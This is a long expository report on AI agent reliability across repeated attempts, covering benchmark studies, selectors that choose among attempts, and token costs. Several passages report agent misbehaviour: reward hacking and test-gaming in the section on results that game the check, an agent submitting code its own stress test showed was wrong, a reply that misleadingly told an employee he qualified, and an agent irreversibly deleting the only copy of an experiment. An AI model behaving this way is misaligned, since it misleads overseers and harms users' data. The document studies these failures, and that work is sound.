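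Failures that recur on every attempt sometimes come from a habit that many models share. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 recent models three attempts at each of 97 analyses of manufacturing data. Depending on the model, agents solved between 23% and 37% of the tasks at least once (pass@3) and between 10% and 29% all three times (pass^3). In 18 of the tasks, a check shows that the production process is unstable. The agent should then change its plan rather than calculate capability indices, which describe how well a process stays within its limits and are meaningful only if the process is stable. Of 234 first attempts at these tasks, 216 calculated the indices anyway, and only six followed the valid route to the end.

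This strict score overstates the harm, because it counts the calculation as an error even if the report doesn't use it. Experts reviewed 32 failures to stop or change course. In 17 of them the report relied on the invalid result, and in the other 15 it either left it out or used an acceptable alternative. Still, a client who ordered three attempts at such an analysis could easily receive three reports with the same mistake.

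Changing the instructions can help where repeating the task doesn't. Peng and colleagues told the agents that a justified stop counted as finishing the job. GPT-6 Astra then stopped or changed course correctly in 79% of the cases that called for it, up from 23%. It also became too cautious, and its correct decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%. Twelve of the 13 models still made the right choice in fewer than half of the cases that called for stopping or changing course, so treating a finished report as what the client wants is not the only reason agents continue when they shouldn't.

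### Whether reliability lags behind accuracy

Accuracy on agent tests has risen quickly. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, asked whether agents have become more dependable at the same pace. Borrowing from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, they divide reliability into four parts:

- Consistency is whether repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources.
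- Robustness is whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks rules, such as charging a customer without permission, and how serious the consequences are.

The researchers, all at Princeton, gave 14 models five attempts at each task in two benchmarks. GAIA's questions require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and in τ-bench the agent deals with simulated airline customers. Over 18 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability (the average of the first three parts) rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

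Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has since added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but their reliability again improved much less. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

The update also corrected the formula for consistency of outcomes. The original gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results, whether the agent had succeeded once in five attempts or four times. The new formula is (2p - 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed, so four successes out of five now score 0.36. The researchers also found that agents could find the answers to GAIA questions, either in a file they had access to or on websites that host copies of the test. They blocked access to both, because an agent that finds the answers in only some attempts will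 look more accurate and less consistent than it is.

The slow rise in reliability comes partly from how the score works. Across the 15 agents on the tracker, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. A weak agent can score well on reliability because failing every time counts as perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 for consistency of outcomes. It also scores the maximum of 1.00 for coping with tool faults, because this measure compares accuracy with and without faults, and the agent had little accuracy to lose. Since reliability starts this high, it has less room to rise than accuracy does. The lack of progress on GAIA is harder to explain this way, because the models compared there are all recent and fairly strong.

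The tracker's update doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, and the Thinkingbox results for OpenAI's models show the opposite pattern. From GPT-5.4 to Astra, pass@1 fell by seven points, but the number of tasks passed in all 20 attempts rose from 128 to 231. This result covers only one benchmark and one aspect of reliability. There is good evidence from two benchmarks that reliability lags accuracy for models up to about spring 2026, but this isn't a general rule.

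Another result from Princeton is that repeated attempts differ more in the order of their actions than in the kinds of action. An agent that handles orders might charge the card before checking the stock in some attempts and after checking it in others. Either sequence passes if nothing interrupts it, but if the agent crashes between the two steps, only charging first can leave a customer who has paid for an item that is out of stock.

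Eleven of the 15 agents kept at least 97% of their accuracy when the researchers made tools fail at random, but none did when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing the meaning. A firm that sends the agent the same template every week will be less affected by rewording than one whose customers write their own requests. It should still test the agent again whenever it edits the template, because the agent may start to fail a task it always passed before.

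### Whether agents can tell when they have failed

Unreliable agents would be much easier to use if they could identify their wrong results. Rabanser and colleagues had each agent rate its confidence after finishing a task, then measured calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated agent is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. An agent discriminates well if it reports higher confidence for its successes than for its failures.

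An agent can be well calibrated without indicating which of its answers are wrong. Suppose an agent gets three quarters of tax returns right and reports 75% confidence for every one. Its calibration is perfect, but the confidence scores don't help an accountant with fifty returns find the dozen or so that need correcting.

Calibration has improved clearly in recent models, and the best agent on the tracker scores 0.93 out of 1. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but has mostly worsened on GAIA. The tracker measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The 15 agents score between 0.54 and 0.75. The most accurate agent, which gets 80% of tasks right, scores 0.54, so its confidence ratings are almost no help in identifying the 20% it gets wrong.

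Faulty tests also distort these measurements. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, and Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, on which the agents looked better calibrated than on the full set.

How an attempt ends is also a poor guide to whether it succeeded. Li and colleagues examined almost 80,000 failed attempts by 12 models in Thinkingbox. In 81% of them, the agent had changed at least one record and ended with a normal closing message. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error.

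In one failed attempt, an employee with read-only access to a bank's admin panel asked for permission to make changes. The agent tried to grant it, but the tool returned an error because he already had access. Under company policy, the agent should have treated the upgrade as a new request, but it never recovered from the error. Its reply began by telling the employee that he qualified for the new access, so someone who read only the reply would have had little reason to look further.

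### What repeated attempts show about longer tasks

The bug fixes, customer requests and look-ups in these experiments are mostly short. A Thinkingbox task takes four to nine actions on average, depending on the business. Even in χ-Bench, which its developers describe as a test of long workflows, people needed 21 steps on average. χ-Bench doesn't report how long they worked.

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) made task length the main variable. They wrote 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, divided equally among four ranges of length: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to two hours, and two hours or more. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 completed attempts. The lengths are estimates, which the researchers checked against their own times on a sample of tasks.

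In software, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. These scores include partial credit, so they aren't success rates. In one task about a slow database query, for example, an agent gets 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for a fix, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the project's tests. An attempt that fails the tests but does everything else still scores 0.80.

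Longer document tasks may contain more material without many more chances to go wrong, much like the long videos in METR's comparison. Khanal and colleagues estimated the number of tool calls separately from human time for this reason. In software, a six-hour job is much riskier than a one-hour job, but the same may not be true of document work. A six-hour document job could still go wrong, since even the shortest document tasks lost about a quarter of the available credit.

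The researchers also compared the variance of pass@1 across tasks of 30 minutes to two hours with its variance across the shortest tasks. The variance across the longer tasks was at least 2.37 times as large for the strongest models and at most 1.26 times as large for weaker ones. They interpret the larger ratio as a sign of ability, which makes sense, because pass@1 varies very little for a model that fails nearly every long task. But the ratio measures variation between tasks, not between attempts at the same task, so it would rise even if the strong models always passed half of the long tasks and always failed the rest.

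Khanal and colleagues also looked for meltdowns, in which an agent stops making coherent progress and starts to repeat itself or contradict what it found earlier. They report the highest rates, up to 19%, for the strongest models, which they suggest is because these models try more ambitious plans. Their detector flags a sudden increase in disorder over five tool calls. It would probably miss an agent that makes the same call over and over, which is one of their examples of a meltdown, so the true rate could be higher. On long tasks, adding a memory to the harness lowered the partial-credit score or left it unchanged for all ten models.

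There is little data on repeated attempts at tasks that take a person more than a few hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested two versions of a model on a simulated task that would take a person about 20 hours. The first finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer checkpoint (saved version) finished it in 6 of 10. This is weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better, because two equally good agents with nine successes between them would split those successes at least this unevenly 37% of the time.

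METR has repeated attempts at more long tasks than any other group covered here, but only a few dozen of those tasks are eight hours or longer. When GPT-5 attempted tasks near its 50% horizon, it mostly got the same result on every attempt at a given task. This suggests that models still commonly fail some tasks on every attempt as tasks get harder. For jobs that take a skilled person an afternoon, nobody has yet published an experiment as large as Thinkingbox, which has hundreds of tasks and twenty attempts at each.

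## Experiments that choose one result from several attempts

If an agent gets a task right on some attempts and wrong on others, a client can request several attempts and keep one. Pass@k is the upper limit on the success rate of this method, but a real selector sometimes picks a wrong result even when another attempt is right. In experiments that also report pass@1, the effect of choosing among finished attempts has ranged from a slight loss to a gain of about eight percentage points over a single attempt.

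### How often an accepted result is correct

Suppose a share p of an agent's attempts is correct, and a selector accepts a share a of the correct results and a share b of the wrong ones. The probability that an accepted result is correct is

pa / (pa + (1 - p)b)

Suppose an agent succeeds 30% of the time and a selector accepts 90% of correct results and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, the selector accepts 27 correct results and 14 wrong ones, so 66% of accepted results are correct. If the agent succeeds only 5% of the time, the same selector accepts 4.5 correct results for every 19 wrong ones, so only 19% of accepted results are correct.

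More attempts don't raise these figures. The table assumes that the client keeps requesting independent attempts, up to a limit, and takes the first one the selector accepts.

| Attempts allowed | p = 30%, perfect selector | p = 30%, this selector | p = 5%, perfect selector | p = 5%, this selector |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 61% | 23% | 14% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 66% | 64% | 19% |
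| 100 | 100% | 66% | 99% | 19% |

After 100 attempts at the harder task, at least one result is almost certainly correct, but the client receives a wrong one four times out of five.

The selector multiplies the odds of a correct result by a/b, the share of correct results it accepts divided by the share of wrong ones, which is 4.5 here. If a selector accepts 90% of correct results and p, the share of attempts that are correct, is 30%, it can accept only about 2% of wrong results for an accepted result to be 95% likely to be correct. When p is 5%, it can accept only about 0.25%. A stricter selector can therefore be much more useful even if it rejects more correct results. One that accepts 60% of correct results and 5% of wrong ones reaches 84% at p = 30%, though it needs 4.7 attempts on average to accept one, compared with 2.4 for the first selector.

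On tasks that the agent never solves, every accepted result is wrong, so extra attempts can only replace "no result" with a wrong one. If b is 20%, the chance of accepting at least one wrong result rises from 20% after one attempt to 89% after ten.

In 2024, Brown and colleagues found in *Large Language Monkeys* that the share of problems solved at least once kept rising with more attempts, but the share solved when voting or a scoring model chose the answer levelled off after a few hundred. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan showed the same year in *Inference Scaling fLaws* that imperfect tests limit what repeated attempts can achieve, so a weak model given many attempts may never match a single attempt by a stronger one.

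In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide data from which a and b can be calculated for real models. They asked six models whether the records of agents' attempts contained a mistake, and compared the answers with human labels. The attempts came from SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench (whose tasks require work in a command-line terminal) and a set of biology analyses. The table shows approximate values for two of the models on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench.

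| Judge and tasks | Correct attempts accepted (a) | Faulty attempts accepted (b) | Accepted result correct, if p = 30% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6, SWE-bench | 83% | 68% | 34% |
| GPT-5.5, SWE-bench | 45% | 18% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Terminal-Bench | 49% | 8% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5, Terminal-Bench | 20% | 2% | 80% |

On SWE-bench, using Opus 4.6 to choose a result would be hardly better than taking the first one. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 rejects nearly all faulty attempts but also four out of five correct ones, so if 30% of attempts were correct, a client would need about 13 attempts before the model accepted one. Agents sometimes recover from a mistake and still finish the task, so these figures are only a rough guide to how well the models judge finished work.

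The formula applies to selectors that accept or reject each attempt. Many selectors instead score every attempt and choose the one with the highest score. These can do better than the formula predicts if the highest scores nearly always go to correct results. But more attempts make a selector more likely to choose a wrong result if the highest scores go to wrong ones.

### Tests, votes and merged answers

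For the login repair, the simplest selector runs the project's tests and discards any change that fails. This costs little, and b is then the share of wrong repairs that pass. But the tests have to be ones the team already has. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict test results without running the code, and used it to choose among eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task. Success rose from 55.0% to 68.2%. But the model's input includes the benchmark's own tests and the correct repair, so it grades attempts against a known answer, and a client without one shouldn't expect a similar gain.

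Voting picks the most common answer, so it misses a correct answer that is less common than a wrong one. It also needs answers that a program can compare. It can work for a refund but not for a login repair, because two correct repairs rarely contain the same code. In *TRACE*, Zhou, Xiong and Tan (2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching, where voting often misses a correct answer found by one of the attempts. Their selector uses the evidence behind each answer, such as whether several attempts found the same document through different searches. With 16 attempts at each question on three sets of long search tasks, it averaged 78.6%, about three points more than voting. On simpler web questions, it did almost as well with 8 attempts as voting did with 64.

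Voting is riskier for a tax return because all the attempts read the same papers. If each of five attempts independently has a 20% chance of misreading the scanned W-2 as $26,000, the majority will be wrong only 6% of the time. But if the scan is so poor that each attempt makes that mistake 60% of the time, the majority will be wrong 68% of the time with five attempts and 85% of the time with 25. Shared errors also explain why a second attempt exposed only some of GPT-5's wrong answers in the tax experiment by Jurayj and colleagues.

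Comparing the returns line by line is more useful. If three attempts enter $26,000 and two enter $21,000, the accountant knows which document to check, whichever figure has the majority. The comparison should cover only the entries that come from documents or the client's answers. A tax engine can then calculate everything else, which removes arithmetic errors and avoids a return that takes its wages from one attempt and its adjusted gross income from another. If all the attempts misread the scan in the same way, the comparison won't reveal the error. This would be less likely if they read the scan with different tools or checked it against the worker's last payslip of the year.

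Another option is to have a model read all the attempts and write a new answer. Merging can combine facts that no single attempt found together, but it can also add mistakes that none of them made. Zhou and colleagues' selector got 45.2% and 49.2% of web questions right when choosing among attempts by two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The best merging methods, which used the larger Qwen3-32B, got 43.9% and 48.0%. The difference is small, but someone would also have to check a merged tax return from the beginning, whereas a selected one comes with a record of how the agent produced each figure.

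### Agents choosing among their own attempts

The agent itself is the obvious candidate to choose among its attempts. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 496 search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. Every agent had to pick its tools from one large set, as a general assistant would, instead of receiving only those meant for the task. GPT-5 had the best average score, 47.1%.

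Allowing four attempts instead of one raised the share of tasks solved at least once by about half on average, so an agent with a pass@1 of 40% would have a pass@4 of about 60%. The researchers tried three ways of choosing one result: voting, asking the agent to judge each attempt separately, and pairwise comparison, in which the agent repeatedly compares two attempts and keeps the better one until only one remains. None of these methods consistently came close to the pass@4 limit, and in some cases performance fell as the number of attempts rose.

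The results for separate judgements are hard to interpret because the reported score measures how often the agent approves correct attempts, but not how often it approves incorrect ones. An agent that approved everything would get a perfect score, although it would be useless for choosing between attempts. Pairwise comparison is a better test because the agent has to choose one result, and the score depends on whether that result is correct.

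The same problem affects the finding that GPT-5 was generally worse at judging other models' attempts than those models were themselves. Li and colleagues suggest that models understand their own way of working better. But models may also be lenient towards their own work, which would raise both a and b.

The selector that needs the least computation uses the probabilities the model assigned to tokens while writing. It treats the model as more confident when the probability was concentrated on very few tokens, and picks the attempt with the highest average confidence. Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, using programming problems and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Across all the problems, correct solutions had higher average confidence. On hard problems, where fewer than a fifth of attempts succeeded, wrong solutions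 had the higher average, 9.03 against 8.79 on the paper's scale. Wrong solutions also had most of the very highest values, which are the ones this selector picks.

This comparison mixes attempts at different problems, but a selector has to choose among attempts at the same problem. Some of the difference may come from problems that the model treated as simple but never solved. Still, the result is a good reason not to use confidence to choose among attempts at hard tasks, where clients most need a reliable selector.

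Kong and colleagues explain this by saying that a model that is very confident from the start has often committed to one approach without considering others. Their own score rewards high confidence at the end of the reasoning and penalizes it at the beginning. Choosing solutions by this score raised accuracy on the full set of programming problems from 65.7% for a single attempt to 69.7%. Each solution is a single piece of reasoning and code, much shorter than the work in this report's two running examples, so the gain may not carry over to them.

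### A small model trained to find mistakes

Rahman and colleagues also trained a selector called Scout. It has 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is very small by current standards. They trained it on about 1,900 attempts in which every step was labeled correct or incorrect. To select a result, Scout reads the record of each attempt, estimates the probability that the attempt is correct, and chooses the one with the highest estimate.

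| Selector | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (pass@1) | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Scout | 90.2% | 78.0% |

All the selectors chose from the same attempts, five per task on Terminal-Bench and three on SWE-bench Verified. Gemini 3 Flash did slightly worse than random choice on Terminal-Bench, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost no better than random choice on SWE-bench Verified. A capable general model is therefore not necessarily good at choosing between attempts.

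Scout's lead is large only on Terminal-Bench, where it beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by about five of the 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, it beat Gemini 3 Flash by three tasks out of 500. Its training data also contained other attempts at tasks from both benchmarks, mostly from Terminal-Bench, so Scout may have learned about these particular tasks as well as about mistakes in general.

The biology analyses are a fairer test, because Scout had not trained on any of them. Choosing among 16 attempts raised success on these analyses from 50.1% to 53.2%. The gain appears real but is modest for so many attempts, and a firm with its own kind of work should expect a gain closer to this one than to the result on Terminal-Bench. The manuscript has placeholders where some results should be, so its numbers may still change.

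### Selectors that gather new evidence

A model that only reads the record of an attempt has to rely on what the agent chose to look at. If the agent never opened the mobile app's login page, the record won't show that its repair locks mobile users out. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a selector that runs its own checks on the finished work.

The selector is a group of agents with separate jobs. One lists what the task requires, using only the task description and facts about the starting state. It doesn't see the attempt, so the agent that did the work can't persuade it to accept an easier goal, such as passing the tests provided. Other agents propose a way to check each requirement, run the check and review the evidence. Ordinary code then turns the results into one of five verdicts, from "verified" to "refuted". A check that crashes or can't run never counts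 in an attempt's favour.

The experiment used 445 existing attempts at the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, five per task. All five attempts passed on 50 tasks and all five failed on three, so the selector's choice could change the result on only the other 36.

| Selector | All 89 tasks | The 36 tasks with mixed results |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scoring from the record, same model as the agent-based selector | 74 | 24 |
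| Scoring from the record, best published version | about 78 | about 28 |
| Agent-based selector | 80 | 30 |
| Perfect selector | 86 | 36 |

The paper emphasises the agent-based selector's lead of six tasks over the scoring method when both use the same underlying model. Its lead over the best published version of that method is only about two tasks. The counting also favours the agent-based selector. It has few possible verdicts, so several attempts can tie for first place, and a task counts as a success if any of the tied attempts passed. A client who can submit only one would sometimes pick an attempt that failed.

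The breakdown of the tasks also means that pass@1, the average result of a random choice, is between 57 and 79 tasks, depending on how many attempts passed in the mixed group. The agent-based selector beats the top of this range, before any allowance for ties. The weaker scoring method succeeded on 74 tasks, which is within the range, so that figure alone doesn't show that it was better than chance.

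Sun and colleagues also found that the scores differed little. Of the 180 attempts at mixed tasks, 139 scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. The median gap between a task's highest and second-highest scores was 0.049, and the gap was below 0.02 for 14 of the 36 tasks. A selector could still rank attempts correctly while using only a small part of the scale. But with gaps this narrow, even slight randomness in the scores will often change which attempt is chosen, and a client who sees scores of 0.51 and 0.50 has little reason to trust one result over the other.

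A selector can still make mistakes when it gathers fresh evidence. On two tasks, the agent-based selector approved a faulty attempt because it checked the work against files that the attempt had itself changed. On two others, it rejected the only good attempt because it read a requirement too literally, and on the last two it couldn't run the checks that mattered. A selector for tax returns could easily make the first kind of mistake by comparing the return with a worksheet that the agent had filled in from the bad scan. To avoid this, it would have to check the scan itself or go back to the employer.

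In a simpler version, the agent makes a second attempt only when the first looks wrong. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 wrote one to three checks for each simulated workplace, using only public material such as the company's policy. The checks covered the attempt's transcript and the records it had changed. If the attempt failed the checks, the agent tried again with feedback. The second attempt replaced the first only if it passed or scored clearly higher.

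The checks were strict, so they often rejected good attempts but seldom approved bad ones. A wrong rejection leads to an extra attempt, but the client may still get the first result, so this design suits the formula well. The second attempt was the only part of the system whose removal lowered the score in all five repetitions. The system still missed some correct results that a perfect selector would have kept.

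### Choosing at each step instead of at the end

All these methods choose among finished attempts. A selector can also choose among several next actions that the agent proposes, before the agent takes any of them. In the login repair, the agent might propose reading the shared login code or editing only the mobile app. Choosing to read the shared code could prevent a mistake that would otherwise appear in every finished attempt, leaving no correct attempt to select.

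*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with choosing among whole attempts, using all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Its selector, another 4-billion-parameter model, scores each action the agent proposes and prompts the agent for alternatives only if the score is low.

| Method | MiniMax-M2.7 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single attempt (pass@1) | 75.5% | 72.6% |
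| The agent's model picks one of three whole attempts | 75.9% | 74.3% |
| Untrained small model chooses at every step | 76.4% | 72.5% |
| Trained small model chooses only at doubtful steps | 77.2% | 74.3% |
| Perfect choice among three whole attempts | 82.2% | 80.6% |

A perfect selector choosing among three whole attempts would have gained 6.7 points with MiniMax's model and 8 points with DeepSeek's. The models' own choices gained 0.4 and 1.7 points, respectively. Choosing at doubtful steps gained 1.7 points with both models. It needed far less extra work than three whole attempts, since it asked for alternatives at fewer than 4% of steps. The perfect-selector row isn't a strict limit for this method, because a better choice partway through an attempt can lead to a result that none of the three attempts contains.

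The reported variation in most of these scores is about one point either way, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. But all four versions of the step-level selector beat the single attempt with both models, so the whole gain is less likely to be chance. Choosing at every step was no better than choosing at a few, and with DeepSeek's model it didn't improve on a single attempt.

Larger gains are possible if the selector is much stronger than the agent. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) let Kimi-K3 or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash choose among four or eight proposed actions at every step on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table averages the results for the two selectors. Its last two columns give the share of all attempts that ended in the way named in the heading.

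| Agent | Proposals per step | Passed | Submitted a wrong result | Ran out of room in the context window |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1 | 47.5% | 44.9% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 | 52.8% | 38.5% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 8 | 55.2% | 34.6% | 5.9% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 1 | 73.3% | 20.2% | 4.2% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 4 | 77.9% | 19.5% | 1.1% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 8 | 76.7% | 20.9% | 0.1% |

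The selector prevented many of the weaker agent's wrong submissions. With the stronger agent, it mainly kept attempts from getting stuck and hardly changed the share of wrong submissions. This difference matters to someone who delegates work, because an unfinished attempt is an obvious failure, while a wrong result may look finished.

Both agents also needed 40 to 50% fewer steps, partly because the selector avoided repeating commands that had already failed. But each agent and its selector together produced 3.6 to 8.7 times as much text as the agent alone. Kimi-K3 passes about 88% of the same tasks by itself in another harness, so a client with access to it would probably do better to give it the whole job. The experiment shows that good choices during a task can improve an agent, but it doesn't test whether a selector no stronger than the agent could do the same.

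Sun and colleagues had their checking agents report refuted claims to an agent while it worked. The agent passed 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks with these checks and 63 without them. It solved 16 tasks only with the checks and 6 only without them. Each task was attempted once with the checks and once without, so some of these differences would occur between any two attempts. The checks made the work take about ten times as long.

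### Parallel attempts in announced scores and coding products

A published score may already reflect a choice among several attempts. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported two results on SWE-bench Verified, 77.2% for a single attempt and 82.0% with "high compute". To get the higher score, the model made several attempts in parallel, the harness discarded changes that broke the project's visible tests, and an internal model scored the rest and chose one. Anthropic didn't use the hidden tests to choose. A developer who runs the model once should expect a result closer to the first figure, and one who runs it several times also needs a comparable scoring model to approach the second.

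Coding products have offered several attempts at the same request since 2025. OpenAI added an option to Codex that produces multiple solutions, and version 2.0 of the code editor Cursor could run up to eight agents on one prompt. In these early versions, developers compared the results and picked one, so the gain from extra attempts depended on how often they accepted a bad change. Good tests can narrow eight changes to two or three before anyone reads the code.

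### Results that game the check

A selector picks from whatever passes its check, including work that passes for the wrong reason. In the earlier example of ten attempts at a 16-hour task, a selector that relies on the tests would choose among seven results, four of which passed by cheating. More attempts also give the agent more chances to find a loophole. If the agent cheats in 5% of attempts and those attempts score highest, a selector choosing the best score from twenty attempts will pick a cheating one 64% of the time.

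Sun and colleagues found a less obvious case on Terminal-Bench, in a task that asked for code to find the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix, and its eigenvector, faster than a standard library does. One attempt used a quick formula for 2×2 matrices and got full marks on the official tests. The agent-based selector tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which rounding made the answer wrong. The official correctness tests had used only one random matrix of each size, and the speed test never checked the answers.

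The researchers call this reward hacking, which is debatable because the formula is mathematically valid and fails only on unusual inputs. But the agent's own stress test had shown such a failure, and the agent submitted the code anyway. A selector that used only the official tests would have had no reason to reject the code, and one that also ranked results by speed might have preferred it. The benchmark counts this attempt as correct, so a selector that rightly rejects it can lose a point.

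An agent can also do damage along the way that doesn't show in the final result. In one attempt that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted a large directory that held the only copy of a long experiment. The benchmark marked the task as solved. Their audit found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible, and a keyword search would have missed most of these. A selector should therefore check what each attempt did to the rest of the system as well as the file it delivered.

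### Attempts that send, file or pay

Choosing one result also doesn't undo what the other attempts did. If five agents repair the login system in separate copies of the code, the team can keep one copy and delete the rest. But if they all work on the live website, they will overwrite each other's changes. If each agent emails the client to ask about day care, the client gets five emails. If they have access to the firm's bank account, they could pay the same invoice five times.

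Parallel attempts need isolated copies of everything they can change, so Cursor gives each of its parallel agents a separate copy of the project. Bhandari and colleagues point out that isolation is much harder for an agent that works directly on someone's computer, because there is only one computer with those files, open programs and logged-in accounts. They see an advantage in choosing between possible actions at each step, since only the selected action runs. This avoids duplicate actions, but the selected action may still be a mistake, such as a payment to the wrong person.

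Running the attempts one after another has the same problem if the first has lasting effects. The harness can restore a simulated shop's records before the agent tries again, but in a real shop, a refund from the first attempt has already reached the customer, so the second attempt starts from a different state. The agent could issue another refund, or see the first refund and conclude that there is nothing left to do.

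For a tax return, the work can be split so that this rarely matters. The agents prepare separate drafts and have no permission to file or pay. They add their questions to a common list, someone removes the duplicates and asks the client once, and every draft uses the answers. After the selector and the accountant have settled on one return, it is filed in a single step. Sharing the answers brings back one weakness of voting. If the client misremembers how much the family paid for day care, all five drafts will contain the same wrong amount.

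## What an attempt costs and when delegation pays

Five drafts of a tax return cost about five times as much as one, so extra attempts are worthwhile only if they save more than they cost. A single attempt at a bug fix often costs less than a dollar, far less than the time spent checking it is worth, while an attempt at an unsolved maths problem can cost hundreds of dollars. For ordinary professional work, whether delegation saves money usually depends less on the agent's price than on how often the result is right, how long it takes to check and how much a missed error costs.

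### What makes up the bill

Model providers charge by the token, at different rates for different kinds of token. *FlowPlan* (2026), a study of coding agents' token use, distinguishes four kinds. Input tokens are new text in the prompt, and output tokens are what the model writes. The harness sends the whole history with every query, and the provider can store the processed text in a cache to avoid processing it again. Cache-write tokens are those the provider newly stores, and cache-read tokens are those it retrieves.

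Cache reads for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol cost a tenth as much as uncached input. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026) lists the model's prices per million tokens as $2.00 for uncached input, $0.20 for cache reads, $2.50 for cache writes and $10.00 for output.

Suppose an agent starts the login repair with a 20,000-token prompt and queries the model 150 times. Each query adds 1,000 tokens to the record, 400 from the model and 600 from a tool. At those prices, the attempt costs just under $4.

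| Kind of token | Number | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cache reads | 14,006,000 | $2.80 |
| Cache writes | 169,000 | $0.42 |
| Output | 60,000 | $0.60 |
| Total | 14,235,000 | $3.82 |

Nearly three quarters of the cost is for rereading the record. Without a cache, the same attempt would cost about $29. With the cache, doubling the number of queries from 150 to 300 would more than triple the cost, to about $12, because the agent would reread a longer record at each later query. Compacting the record would reduce the cost, but the agent could lose facts it needs.

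How the cost divides between input and output tokens depends on their prices and on how long the attempt lasts. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found that input drove the cost of coding agents even with a cache. But in Smékal's (2026) experiments with Kimi K3, reported in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, output made up 2.7% of the tokens and 51% of the cost. Someone who wants to cut the bill should therefore first check how it divides between the two.

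Cutting tokens can also raise costs. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38% of the text returned by tools raised the bill by 7%, because the agent spent extra turns recovering the missing information. It also cites a 2.5-fold difference in the cost of adding one software feature between harnesses using the same model and the same standard of review.

An attempt costs more than its token charges. Providers may charge separately for web searches, and someone has to pay for the computer that runs the agent's code. An attempt also takes time. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch announcement for the model, OpenAI estimated from simulations that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. For a client with a tax deadline that night, the time saved may matter more than a few dollars.

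### How much the cost varies

Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each task in SWE-bench Verified. The most expensive of the four attempts typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in the most extreme case one attempt used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task.

Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files. An agent that gets stuck will cost more, so the high cost may be a result of the failure, and this pattern doesn't show that a larger budget is useless. But an unusually high cost is a reason to check an attempt more closely.

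Smékal's experiment measured the spread in cost more precisely, with 15 attempts at each combination of task, instructions and reasoning effort. A typical attempt cost $0.12 at the lowest effort and $0.56 at the highest. The typical spread was a factor of 1.34 above or below those figures, so roughly two thirds of attempts at the highest effort would cost between $0.42 and $0.75. All five tasks were bug fixes, and Kimi K3 solved four of them at least 98% of the time. Costs probably vary more on harder tasks, since Bai and colleagues found the largest differences between attempts on the most expensive problems.

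Clearer instructions lowered the average cost but not its spread. Replacing a full specification with a short description of the user's needs raised the cost by 30% on average, and by 115% on one task, with no clear effect on the success rate.

Comparing two harnesses only once can easily mislead someone choosing between them. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) repeated each task ten times and warns that a difference of about 10% on one task may be noise.

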